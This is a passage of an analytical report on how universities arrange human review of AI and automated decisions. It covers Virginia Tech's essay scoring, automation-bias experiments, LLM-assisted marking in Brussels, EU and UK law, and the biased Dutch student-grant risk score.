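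More recent evidence suggests that the shift is continuing. Future Campus' *Workload pain casts shadow over academic careers* (2026) covers another Australian survey, in which academics say that universities have passed them tasks such as timetabling, which central units or professional staff used to handle. One described receiving "how to" guides for everything from digitising readings to hiring casual teachers. Times Higher Education's *Endless restructures ‘make campuses more inefficient, not less’* covers a companion study of professional staff, most of whom said that administrative work limited their ability to support colleagues.

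A named contact can remember last year's problem with the same contract and knows which rule has an exception. But that arrangement favours people who know whom to ask. Drake University, in the US, argues in *Not Sure Whether to Submit a Ticket?* that tickets put every request through the same process "regardless of who you know" and stop a request from depending on one person's availability. A new lecturer with no friends in the finance office may well be better off with a ticket.

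In the University of Canberra's *Staff Feedback 2025 Processes*, staff complained of "opaque service desk routing". If a lecturer can't see who has her request or how to reach them, a common queue may treat people equally only in the sense that everyone waits without knowing why. A university could keep the common queue but put a name and phone number on each ticket, which would preserve much of the consistency and give people someone to talk to.

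None of these surveys appears to have measured trust in the institution before and after people lost someone they could contact. Times Higher Education's *‘Kindness’ of colleagues valued over ‘empty’ managerial promises* (2026) reports that 537 Australian university workers named colleagues and supervisors among their sources of satisfaction. But a worker can like her colleagues and still distrust the university, so this finding doesn't show whether losing a helpful administrator would lower her trust in it.

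### ChatGPT use and loneliness

People sometimes cite *When artificial intelligence substitutes humans in higher education* (Crawford, Allen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that replacing staff with chatbots does harm. For the study, researchers surveyed 387 students in several countries within about nine months of ChatGPT's release. Students reported how often and how long they used ChatGPT, how supported they felt by it and by other people, and how lonely they were. Those who felt more supported by AI tended to be lonelier and to feel less supported by other people. Students who felt more supported by people tended to report better grades and less intention to leave university.

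The study did not examine university administration. The researchers asked about support from friends, family and partners, not from advisers or an enquiry desk. The study is also correlational, and the researchers surveyed participants only once, so students may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already lonely. Joseph Crawford similarly said in Times Higher Education that it was unclear whether AI use lowers performance or struggling students turn to AI more often.

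The link with using AI, as opposed to feeling supported by it, was also very weak. Heavier users felt slightly more supported by ChatGPT, but the researchers call that relationship negligible. They found no significant direct link between use and either grades or plans to leave. The paper's statement that AI has a "net negative effect on achievement" is therefore much stronger than its evidence. The study gives students no reason to worry about asking ChatGPT about a reading list.

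Crawford's most relevant concern for administration is that students may be asking AI for help instead of librarians, advisers and counsellors. The university then doesn't find out that they needed help. This could happen even at a university that keeps all its staff, and the Western Governors survey suggests that it is already common among regular AI users. It would also distort the evidence a university uses to decide whether to keep its enquiry desk. Fewer visits could mean students no longer need the desk, or that those with the most difficult problems have stopped asking.

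To test whether removing contacts lowers trust, a university could close its desks in some departments a year before others, choosing the order at random. It would survey students and staff in both groups before the closures and at intervals afterwards, with separate questions about competence, honesty and concern. It should also survey people who leave during the year, because those who lost the most trust may be among them.

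## Ways of arranging the human check

If a student has nobody to complain to, someone inside the university has to notice the software's mistakes. Staff can check each output, a person and the software can judge the same case separately, or people can handle some cases and leave the rest to the software. Researchers have tested few of these arrangements in universities. The best measurements come from two mathematics courses in Brussels, where markers who checked every AI-proposed mark still saved about 23% of their marking time, though it is unknown how many wrong marks they let through.

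### Two scores for every essay

Virginia Tech, a public university, received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, about 10% more than the year before. Applicants write four short essays of up to 120 words each. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores were more than four points apart. In the 2025–26 cycle, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, one member of the admissions team and one AI system score each essay. If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads it. Only staff make the admission decision.

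Suppose an applicant's essay describes a scheme she ran to drive elderly neighbours to hospital. A reader near the end of a long session takes her for just one of the drivers and gives her a 5. The AI system gives her a 9. Because the scores differ by four points, a second person reads the essay and sees the mistake. Under the old rule, scores of 5 and 9 from two human readers would not have led to a third reading, which required a gap of more than four points.

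Another applicant writes that she kept the books for her neighbourhood's susu, a savings club whose members pay in every week and take turns to collect the pot. The reader has never heard of a susu, assumes it is a household chore and gives her a 5. The AI system makes the same mistake and gives her a 6. Someone who knew what the job involved would have given her a 10. Because the reader's score and the AI system's are only a point apart, no second person reads the essay.

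Comparing a reader's score with an AI system's can expose the reader's error only when the AI system doesn't share it. Suppose each badly misjudges 10% of essays. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both misjudge the same essay only 1% of the time. The comparison then exposes about nine in ten of the reader's mistakes, and about 18% of essays need a second reading. If the AI system instead repeats half of the reader's mistakes, the comparison exposes only the other half, and only 10% of essays need a second reading. A low disagreement rate can mean that both scorers are accurate or that they are wrong about the same essays.

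Virginia Tech's developers may have made their AI system more likely to share human readers' errors. In an August 2025 Forbes interview, which COWC reposted on its college admissions news page, vice provost Juan Espinoza explained that three language models vote on each score. The developers chose this design partly because it disagreed less with human readers. An earlier study co-authored by Louis Hickman, who leads the university's research team, also aimed to match human judgments. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* describes how people rated 3,131 application essays for seven qualities, such as leadership, and how models trained on those ratings successfully reproduced them. That was a different system, but any model that reproduces human ratings well will probably reproduce the raters' blind spots too.

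### What Virginia Tech has not published

The comparison also depends on the reader not seeing the AI score first. Virginia Tech says that the AI system "confirms" the human reader's score, which suggests that the person scores independently. GradPilot, an admissions advice site, says that the person scores first. Espinoza told Forbes that a reader, "whether human or AI", sees only the question and the answers, although he was explaining how the university protects applicants' privacy. The reader probably scores without seeing the AI's score, but the university's announcement and FAQs don't say so. They also don't say whether the second person sees the two earlier scores or how the university combines all three.

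Virginia Tech does not appear to have published how often the person and the AI system disagree, though Espinoza promised research papers. Figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found generally moderate to good agreement. But *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which compared AI and human marks at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, found that both the level of agreement and the best model varied between the three universities. Combining three models' marks came close to matching the best single model, without the need to know which model that was. This is a good reason to use three models, as Virginia Tech does.

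Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that models without special training gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. Virginia Tech's essays are all short, but the developers of its system tested it on the university's own applications. An office that used an ordinary chatbot as its second scorer might give many of its second human readings to thin essays that the chatbot had overrated.

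A disagreement rate would still not include errors that the first reader and the AI system share. To find those, the university would have to give a second person a random sample of the essays on which the two agreed. This need not take long in a small programme. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) built a tool at Purdue University to help staff assess about 1,200 statements of purpose for a summer research programme. A colleague could reread a tenth of them in a day, at four minutes each.

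Espinoza estimated that the AI system would save at least 8,000 hours, assuming two minutes per essay (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). Last year's applicants wrote about 230,000 essays, which would take roughly 7,700 hours to read at that rate. If 10% of essays needed a second reading, that would use about 770 of the hours saved. Most of the time saved was that of the previous second readers, 200 to 300 trained volunteers from the university's faculty and staff, rather than the admissions office's own. Some of these volunteers might have known that a susu is an informal savings club.

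### Telling reviewers to be careful

A cheaper option is to leave the process as it is and warn reviewers about the software. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested this in personnel selection in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*. The 93 participants, about 90% of them students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

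The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the system did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual profiles.

One group read only about how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that its members should check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

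| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed profile pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
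| Rating of their own decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Participants who read the warning opened nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job as those with basic instructions. They did not choose significantly better applicants for either job, but they were more satisfied with their choices. A university that warned its reviewers and then asked them how well they were doing could easily be misled by their answers. The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on checking or on choices.

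For the second job, the only statistically significant increase in checking was in reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, and these could not reveal the built-in errors. Participants who opened more profile pages tended to choose better, so specific advice such as "check the foreign qualifications" might work better than a general warning, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment was also small, and the task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group found more than four of the five suitable applicants on average.

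Kupfer and colleagues also compared a single suitability score with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants chose equally well with either. The researchers advise against single scores, but this result does not support that advice.

Their more promising suggestion is to plant errors in the system and point them out to reviewers who miss them. In earlier experiments on process control, people who had encountered errors during training relied less on the system afterwards. A university could plant invented applications so that no real applicant would suffer. If these made up 2% of a reviewer's files, they would take her about ten minutes in an eight-hour day. The office would also learn how many errors its reviewers miss, which it can't work out from override rates.

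### Letting people adjust the result

Offices that let staff change an automated output usually expect them to correct the worst errors, but people in a 2021 experiment did the opposite. For *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background, region and favourite subject.

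Participants could choose to receive a recommended rank from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers kept the two recommendations within two percentile points of each other and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 points on average. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged and 184 could adjust it first.

Participants chose the model 66% of the time if they could not adjust its recommendation and about 73% if they could. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in the result, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to change them by less when they did.

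They probably couldn't have done much better, because they had the same nine facts as the model, and a prediction is often badly wrong because the pupil is unusual in some way that those facts don't show. A university reviewer who has only the software's data is in much the same position, however careful she is, whereas Georgia State's advisers could at least ask the student for more information.

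The participants also knew little about American schools and never learned how accurate their predictions were. In a later summary of the study, Sele and Chugunova say that the effect of keeping a person in the loop depends on the software's reliability, the person's expertise, and whether she can examine the information behind the recommendation. The power to override may still make staff more willing to use a tool, but that willingness isn't evidence that they use it well.

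### Dividing the cases

A reviewer with her own information can still combine it badly with the software's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI prediction, the clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined assessments of five experienced specialists.

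The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they were highly confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is a form of algorithm aversion. They also treated each prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined.

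An admissions reader could double-count evidence in the same way. Suppose one essay in ten deserves a top score, so the odds are 1 to 9. A strong opening paragraph multiplies those odds by six, making them 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The software then gives the essay a high score. If the reader treats that score as separate evidence of equal strength, she multiplies by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the score was based only on the same opening paragraph, it adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 40%.

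The researchers then calculated that, for most patients, the best arrangement would have been to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. Few patients would have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, although many more would have if radiologists had combined the two kinds of information correctly. The researchers based this calculation on data from the experiment and did not test the arrangement in a working hospital.

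A university that copied this would let software mark the answers on which it was reliable and give the rest to human markers who never saw the software's marks. The university would need to know which answers the software could mark reliably. The Brussels mathematics team tried to identify them by having a model mark each answer five times. They expected widely scattered marks to indicate an error, but found no cut-off that reliably separated errors from harmless variation. This division would also leave some students' work without a human reader, which the Nottingham participants thought disrespectful and which may raise legal problems.

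### Judging before looking

A university can instead have a person judge every case but hide the automated output until that person has decided. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received support from what they believed was an AI system, either before or after giving their own judgment. Wrong support made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

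This is the most direct evidence for judging first, but it comes from simulated court cases and the main finding is about wrong outputs. Someone who has already decided may also be slower to accept a correction, so the university might lose part of the benefit when the software is right. In one version of the radiology experiment, the radiologists assessed each patient without AI before they saw the AI's prediction. The researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis, but they used that version to check their other estimates rather than to test whether judging first is better.

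Staff may also prefer to look at applicants before they see an automated ranking. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who did this were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first.

British universities have arrived at similar advice through experience. Jisc, which supports technology in UK colleges and universities, ran a pilot in which institutions tried AI tools for marking and feedback, on the one firm condition that a person kept oversight. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports that this proved harder than expected. Academics might glance over the student's work and the AI's feedback and then click "next".

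Jisc does not attribute this to laziness. The institutions had adopted the tools to reduce workload, so staff expected to be able to trust the output to some extent. If academics put significant effort into reviewing everything, Jisc asks in its account of the findings, "then what is the purpose of using AI at all?"

Jisc recommends that academics read a student's work and make notes before they see any AI feedback. They would judge its overall quality and identify what stands out, and the AI would then compare it with the marking criteria and write detailed feedback. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI products, thinks this would give students richer feedback sooner but take academics the same effort. The California Institute of Technology divides the roles in a similar way, with an AI tool interviewing applicants on video about research they have submitted and faculty then reviewing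 the interview.

The report on the pilot gives no marking times or error rates, so it doesn't show how many academics only glanced at the work, or whether making notes first stopped them from doing so.

### Checking every mark in Brussels

Markers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel saw the AI's mark before they gave their own, and they saved time. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes six tests in two undergraduate courses. Each test lasted ten minutes and had two handwritten exercises. Together the tests could add at most one point to an exam grade out of 20.

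The system scanned the answer sheets, cut out each answer and removed anything that identified the student. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed marking key. The system then proposed the highest of the five marks, because the researchers considered it worse to mark a student too low than too high. The human marker saw the answer, all five marks and the model's reasoning, and had to accept or overrule the proposal.

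In the timing study, six experienced markers each marked two questions with and without the AI's help. The AI reduced marking time by an average of 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 40.5%. (The paper's introduction gives 16% and does not explain the difference.) In the 12 comparisons, markers were clearly faster with the AI nine times, equally fast once and slower twice. In both slower cases, the marker had used the AI before marking the question by hand, and so may still have been getting used to it.

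The 23.3% does not include the work of preparing the tests. Staff had to write full solutions, revise the marking keys repeatedly and check student numbers by hand. One early key gave four points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one irrelevant to solving the problem.

Suppose 200 students take all six tests and each of the 2,400 answers takes two minutes to mark by hand. Marking would take 80 hours without AI, and the AI would save about 19 of them, with a confidence interval of one to 32 hours. If each of the 12 marking keys took an extra hour and a half to perfect, the 18 hours of preparation would use up nearly all of the expected saving in the first year. The university would save more time overall if it could reuse the questions.

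Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report that markers agreed with GPT-5.1 about as closely as two markers working without AI agreed with each other, and sometimes more closely. They take this as a sign that the marking stayed accurate, but the markers had seen GPT-5.1's marks first, so they would also have agreed with it if they had accepted its mistakes. The researchers themselves see signs of anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their judgment towards it.

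In about 3% of comparisons, the gap between the marker's mark and GPT-5.1's was larger than the gap generally found between two human markers. Encouragingly, this suggests that markers overruled some large errors. Any errors they missed would appear in the data as agreement. To count these missed errors, the university would need a reference mark from several people who had not seen the AI's proposal.

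A commercial marking system has even higher acceptance rates, which are just as hard to interpret. AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026) is a sponsored article by Peregrine, a company that sells a critical thinking test with AI scoring. It reports that faculty at 13 institutions left the AI's scores unchanged about 90% to 92% of the time, across 7,406 responses. On the criterion they changed most often, they changed 719 scores, raising 81% of them. Faculty therefore correct some harsh AI scores, but the article can't show how many other harsh scores they left unchanged.

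Peregrine also lets each programme decide how much to review, and some review only a selection of the scores. The article doesn't say whether the company excluded unread scores from its figures. If it didn't, scores that nobody opened count as accepted by faculty.

Peregrine's separate test is more useful because 10 or 11 faculty members scored the same responses independently. They agreed with the AI at least as well as with each other. If the company also published how often their scores matched the AI's exactly, readers could tell whether 90% acceptance is suspiciously high. For example, a match rate of 60% among people who had not seen the AI's score would suggest that many reviewers deferred to the AI.

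The Brussels markers could see the AI's reasoning, but the study didn't test whether that helped them find errors. The second experiment that Goulas and colleagues registered would test this with school teachers and also ask them about workload. Data collection was due to finish by the end of January 2026, but the registry lists no results.

### Reading time and independent judgment

The table shows the estimated staff time for scoring 10,000 short essays once or twice, at Virginia Tech's two minutes per reading. The estimates assume that a tenth of essays need a second reading when a person and AI score separately. They also assume that software allowed to decide alone does so for half the essays, and that staff audit a tenth of those.

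| Arrangement | Where the evidence comes from | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two people score separately | Virginia Tech's practice until 2025, without published error rates | 667, plus third readings |
| One person and AI score separately | Virginia Tech's practice since 2025, without published error rates | 333, plus 33 for second readings |
| A person judges first, then sees the AI output | Simulated court cases, and advice from the UK marking pilot | 333, plus time to reconsider |
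| A person checks the AI's proposed score | Timed marking in Brussels mathematics courses | About 256 (198 to 330) |
| The same, with a warning about errors | Students playing recruiters | About 256, plus any extra checking |
| People and AI each decide half the cases | A calculation from radiology | 167, plus 17 for audits |

The estimate of 256 hours assumes that the Brussels saving would also apply to essays, which is uncertain because essays have no detailed list of correct steps to mark against. It also excludes the work of building, testing and maintaining the software.

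Virginia Tech saves a lot of time because two people used to read every essay. If a course with only one marker per script added a separate AI score, marking would take about 10% longer because of second readings, but it would find some errors that nobody looks for now. That seems a good use of the software where a mark counts for a lot, since the marker still judges the work without seeing the AI's score. The Brussels arrangement is easier to justify for a ten-minute test worth a fraction of a point.

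## What the law asks of human review

The law, as well as cost and accuracy, limits how a university arranges its human checks. The European Union's AI Act will require that staff who oversee certain kinds of university software can override it, and data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. British courts can strike down a decision if the official responsible for it effectively let someone else make it. But it is much easier to show that a reviewer has the power to intervene than to show that the reviewer corrects mistakes. In the Netherlands, the state agency that pays student grants used a risk score that flagged students with a non-European background twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and their choices raised the ratio to about six to one.

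### High-risk uses in education

The AI Act places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list has four entries for education:

| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions | Software that scores applicants' essays |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes marks |
| Assessing what level of education someone should receive or can enter | A placement test that decides who may start a degree |
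| Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that watches students by webcam in an online exam |

Most routine administration, including timetabling, drafting emails and answering questions about deadlines, falls outside the list. Chatbot providers must still make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Edith Cowan's automatic rank adjustment would probably not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written.

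Some of the tools in between are hard to classify. An alert that a student may fail arguably evaluates learning outcomes, but it could also count as a prediction about something else. The entry on prohibited behaviour refers to tests, so read literally it would not cover a detector that checks essays written at home, though the consequences for an accused student can be just as serious. The Australian misconduct cases arose from this kind of detector.

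A system on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk. The exemption can cover software that looks for departures from earlier human decisions, if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed assessment "without proper human review". The preamble gives the example of software that checks, after marking, whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people can over-rely on a system even if its provider intends it only as support. The exemption does not specify what the human reviewer must do, and no authority checks the provider's judgment before the system goes on sale.

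This gap is narrower for admissions than for marking because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance, so a system that scores applicants on their predicted success would remain high-risk.

Universities have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk system duties that apply to the uses in the table. An amendment postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

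### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

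People can know about automation bias and still show it. The warning in Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment did not significantly improve choices, and the training in Skitka's cockpit study reduced only commission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that a provider will nevertheless think it has met the legal requirement by adding a paragraph to the manual.

The clause on automation bias binds only the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes. The provider of a marking tool can design a clear screen and explain the bias, but only the university can decide whether a marker has 40 or 200 scripts to finish by Friday.

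Laux and Ruschemeier answer the first criticism by arguing that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so telling reviewers about the bias isn't enough if they keep making the same mistakes. They answer the second by reading Articles 14 and 26 together. If awareness of automation bias is part of proper oversight, the training and support that deployers owe their staff should cover it. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research, so that providers' obligations change with the evidence.

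This reading of the text is persuasive but would be hard to enforce. It is rarely possible to prove from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it, since the reviewer may have made the same mistake without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions or check the timing of reviewers' decisions for signs of inattention. A log showing that someone approved 60 refusals in ten minutes would be fairly strong evidence. A university would have better evidence about its own reviewers if it had planted invented applications with known errors, which is one of the designs suggested for recruitment.

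The experts would also need to know what the right decision was, and the parties may disagree about that when the question is one of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that promises to select people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. This warns the reviewer of a possible problem, but the difference is one person, and missing the provider's threshold does not settle whether the selection breaches European discrimination law. Two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions without either having deferred to the software.

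Automation bias is the only bias the Act mentions. Because it omits algorithm aversion, providers might encourage reviewers to reject too many outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred occasional human error to a loss of human control. That preference harms applicants whom the software correctly recommends but a suspicious reviewer turns down.

### Decisions based solely on software

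The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a tool is on the AI Act's list. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A refused university place would very probably qualify, but a chatbot's answer about library hours would not. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

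In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a university to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency said that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have lost protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

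Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. A university could therefore satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22. The ruling applies most clearly where an outside company scores applicants and admissions staff almost always follow its scores. How far it applies is less certain when a university calculates the score itself, because the university can then explain both the score and the decision.

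It may also be hard to tell how strongly staff draw on a score, because they may often agree with it without deferring to it. A university could test this by varying the score at random, as in the American admissions experiment. The score had only a small effect on decisions there, which is some evidence that officers did not draw strongly on it.

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An academic who glances at an AI-proposed mark and clicks "next", a risk raised in the Jisc pilot, would have trouble showing meaningful involvement.

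The same Act also made automation easier. Organisations may now make most significant decisions using software alone, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A student whose refusal was openly automated therefore has a right to ask for a person to intervene. But if a member of staff nominally reviewed the refusal and approved it after ten seconds, the university may say that a person was already involved, and the student first has to argue that this involvement was not meaningful.

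### Discretion that staff must use

British administrative law offers another argument, which doesn't depend on any rule about data or AI. If Parliament gives an official the power to decide something, that official has to consider the case. Officials may not "fetter" their discretion by mechanically following a policy, or hand the decision to someone else without legal authority. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argue that uncritical reliance on software probably breaks these rules. Officials fetter their discretion if they blindly follow their department's own algorithm, and may have delegated it to a supplier if the algorithm is the supplier's.

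Kazim and Tomlinson point to a 1970 case, *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*. The housing minister had refused permission to extract gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court set the refusal aside because he had in effect let the other minister decide. An admissions officer who refuses everyone the software marks "not recommended" is in a similar position. Kazim and Tomlinson say a decision could also be challenged if the official ignored something relevant or didn't find out enough about the facts.

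These arguments concern government bodies and apply less clearly to universities. Courts can review some university decisions, but they treat many disputes as matters of contract, expect students to use the complaints system first, and avoid questions of academic judgment. The argument is strongest where a university's rules give a named officer or panel a real choice, such as whether to expel a student for misconduct. No court had applied it to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, and Zerilli and colleagues found that the issue had received little attention in the six other countries they examined.

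A student would find some cases much easier to prove than others. If a letter from the panel shows that the panel ignored her medical certificate, she can complain about this without proving why it happened. If she claims that the panel always follows the software, she needs records of how often the panel departs from the software's advice, and the university may never have collected them.

Zerilli and colleagues also recommend barring staff from changing the output of software that clearly outperforms people, because interference can make results worse. This advice is hard to reconcile with their legal argument. A reviewer who may not change the output has no discretion, and Article 14 requires that someone be able to disregard the output of a high-risk system. A university that wants to follow the advice would do better to seek legal authority for openly automated decisions than to appoint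 a reviewer without power.

### A Dutch risk score for student grants

The Dutch case is the best-measured example of staff making an automated score's effects worse. The Education Executive Agency (DUO), a state body, pays grants to university and vocational students. Students who live away from their parents receive more, about €165 a month extra in higher education in 2024. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a risk score to look for students who claimed the higher grant while living at home.

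According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, a student's score started with points for a combination of age and distance from the parents' address, with more points for being young and living close by. DUO then multiplied the points by a factor for the type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

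Suppose age and distance gave two students 60 points each. The one on a basic vocational course would score 72 and the one at university 48. Only the vocational student would be classed as high risk, which meant a score of 60 or more. Nobody had tested whether type of education was a good reason for suspicion.

DUO staff then went through the students in each region in order of their scores and chose whom to investigate. Their instructions were to look for students who lived with relatives, near their parents or in crowded homes, and to exclude those living alone or in student housing. Private contractors made unannounced home visits, and DUO based its decisions on their reports. The software therefore never took away a grant by itself, as the education ministry stressed to Amnesty International.

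### The bias in the score and in the selection

DUO held no data on students' ethnic background. In 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied figures for groups of students, and the non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit used them to measure each step separately. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results for 2014, the last year in which all types of students could newly qualify for the grant before a reform. "Non-European background" here means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

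| Group in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receiving the higher grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Classed as high-risk by the score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| High-risk and selected by staff | 2,400 | 73.9% |
| High-risk and passed over by staff | 40,400 | 33.7% |
| Low-risk and selected by staff | 640 | 25.0% |
| Low-risk and passed over by staff | 171,180 | 15.3% |

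Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score. The score did not use ethnicity, but these students were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents, and both factors raised their scores. They were also older on average, which lowered their scores, but not enough to offset the increase.

The staff's choices added much more to the disparity. Among students whom the score had classed as high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin (about 11.5% compared with roughly 2%, based on the audit's figures). Across all risk groups, the ratio was 6.2. In 2019, the ratio among high-risk students was 3.6.

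By a rough calculation, about 32% of the selected students would have had a non-European background if staff had selected as many students from each risk group as they actually did, but had chosen at random within each group. This treats students whose risk the software couldn't calculate as a separate group. The actual share was 63%. So the score, together with the staff's preference for students with high scores, explains the rise from 22% to 32%, and choices within the groups explain the rise from 32% to 63%.

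This calculation probably somewhat overstates the staff's share. Scores in the high-risk group ranged from 60 to 180, and staff started at the top of the list, so some of the difference within the group may come from the score. But the score is unlikely to explain all of it, because even among basic vocational students living within a kilometre of their parents, only 57.5% had a non-European background.

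Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials caused the difference, though it did not investigate how the difference arose. One plausible cause is the instructions, which told staff to consider distance from the parents even though the score already included it, much as the radiologists double-counted evidence from an X-ray. Excluding student housing may also have favoured students of Dutch origin, because other students face discrimination when current residents choose who moves in. PwC, a consultancy investigating for the ministry, also concluded that officials' selection methods had contributed to the discrimination, according to DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024).

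This is not a straightforward case of automation bias. Staff passed over 94% of the students the score classed as high-risk, so anyone who looked only at how often they departed from the score would have thought they were checking it very actively. But they relied on it to decide where to look, since they selected high-risk students about 15 times as often as low-risk ones. The criteria they then applied themselves largely favoured the same students as the score.

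### Home visits and the chance to explain

In 2014, 1,570 of the 2,810 home visits (56%) ended with DUO accepting that the student was entitled to the grant. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive such an unnecessary visit. That ratio is lower than the 6.2 for selection, which means that DUO found misuse in a larger share of its visits to students with a non-European background. Someone defending the staff could use this to argue that they had chosen well which students to visit.

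The ministry made a similar argument for the system as a whole. In 2014, DUO found misuse by 38.9% of the students it selected in this way and by 3.6% of those in a random sample. But a finding of misuse was weak evidence that the student had done anything wrong, because since a 2011 change in the law DUO had needed to show only that a student plausibly did not live at the registered address. The random sample was also too small to establish whether misuse really differed between the groups.

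Amnesty International describes the case of Maureen, a vocational student who lived with her grandmother. Inspectors visited the grandmother's home five days before Maureen left for an internship in Curaçao, when she was staying with her mother and had packed most of her things. They found few of her belongings, and DUO decided that she didn't live there and made her repay €3,500. At the time, DUO did not normally let students explain before it decided, even if they had never spoken to an inspector.

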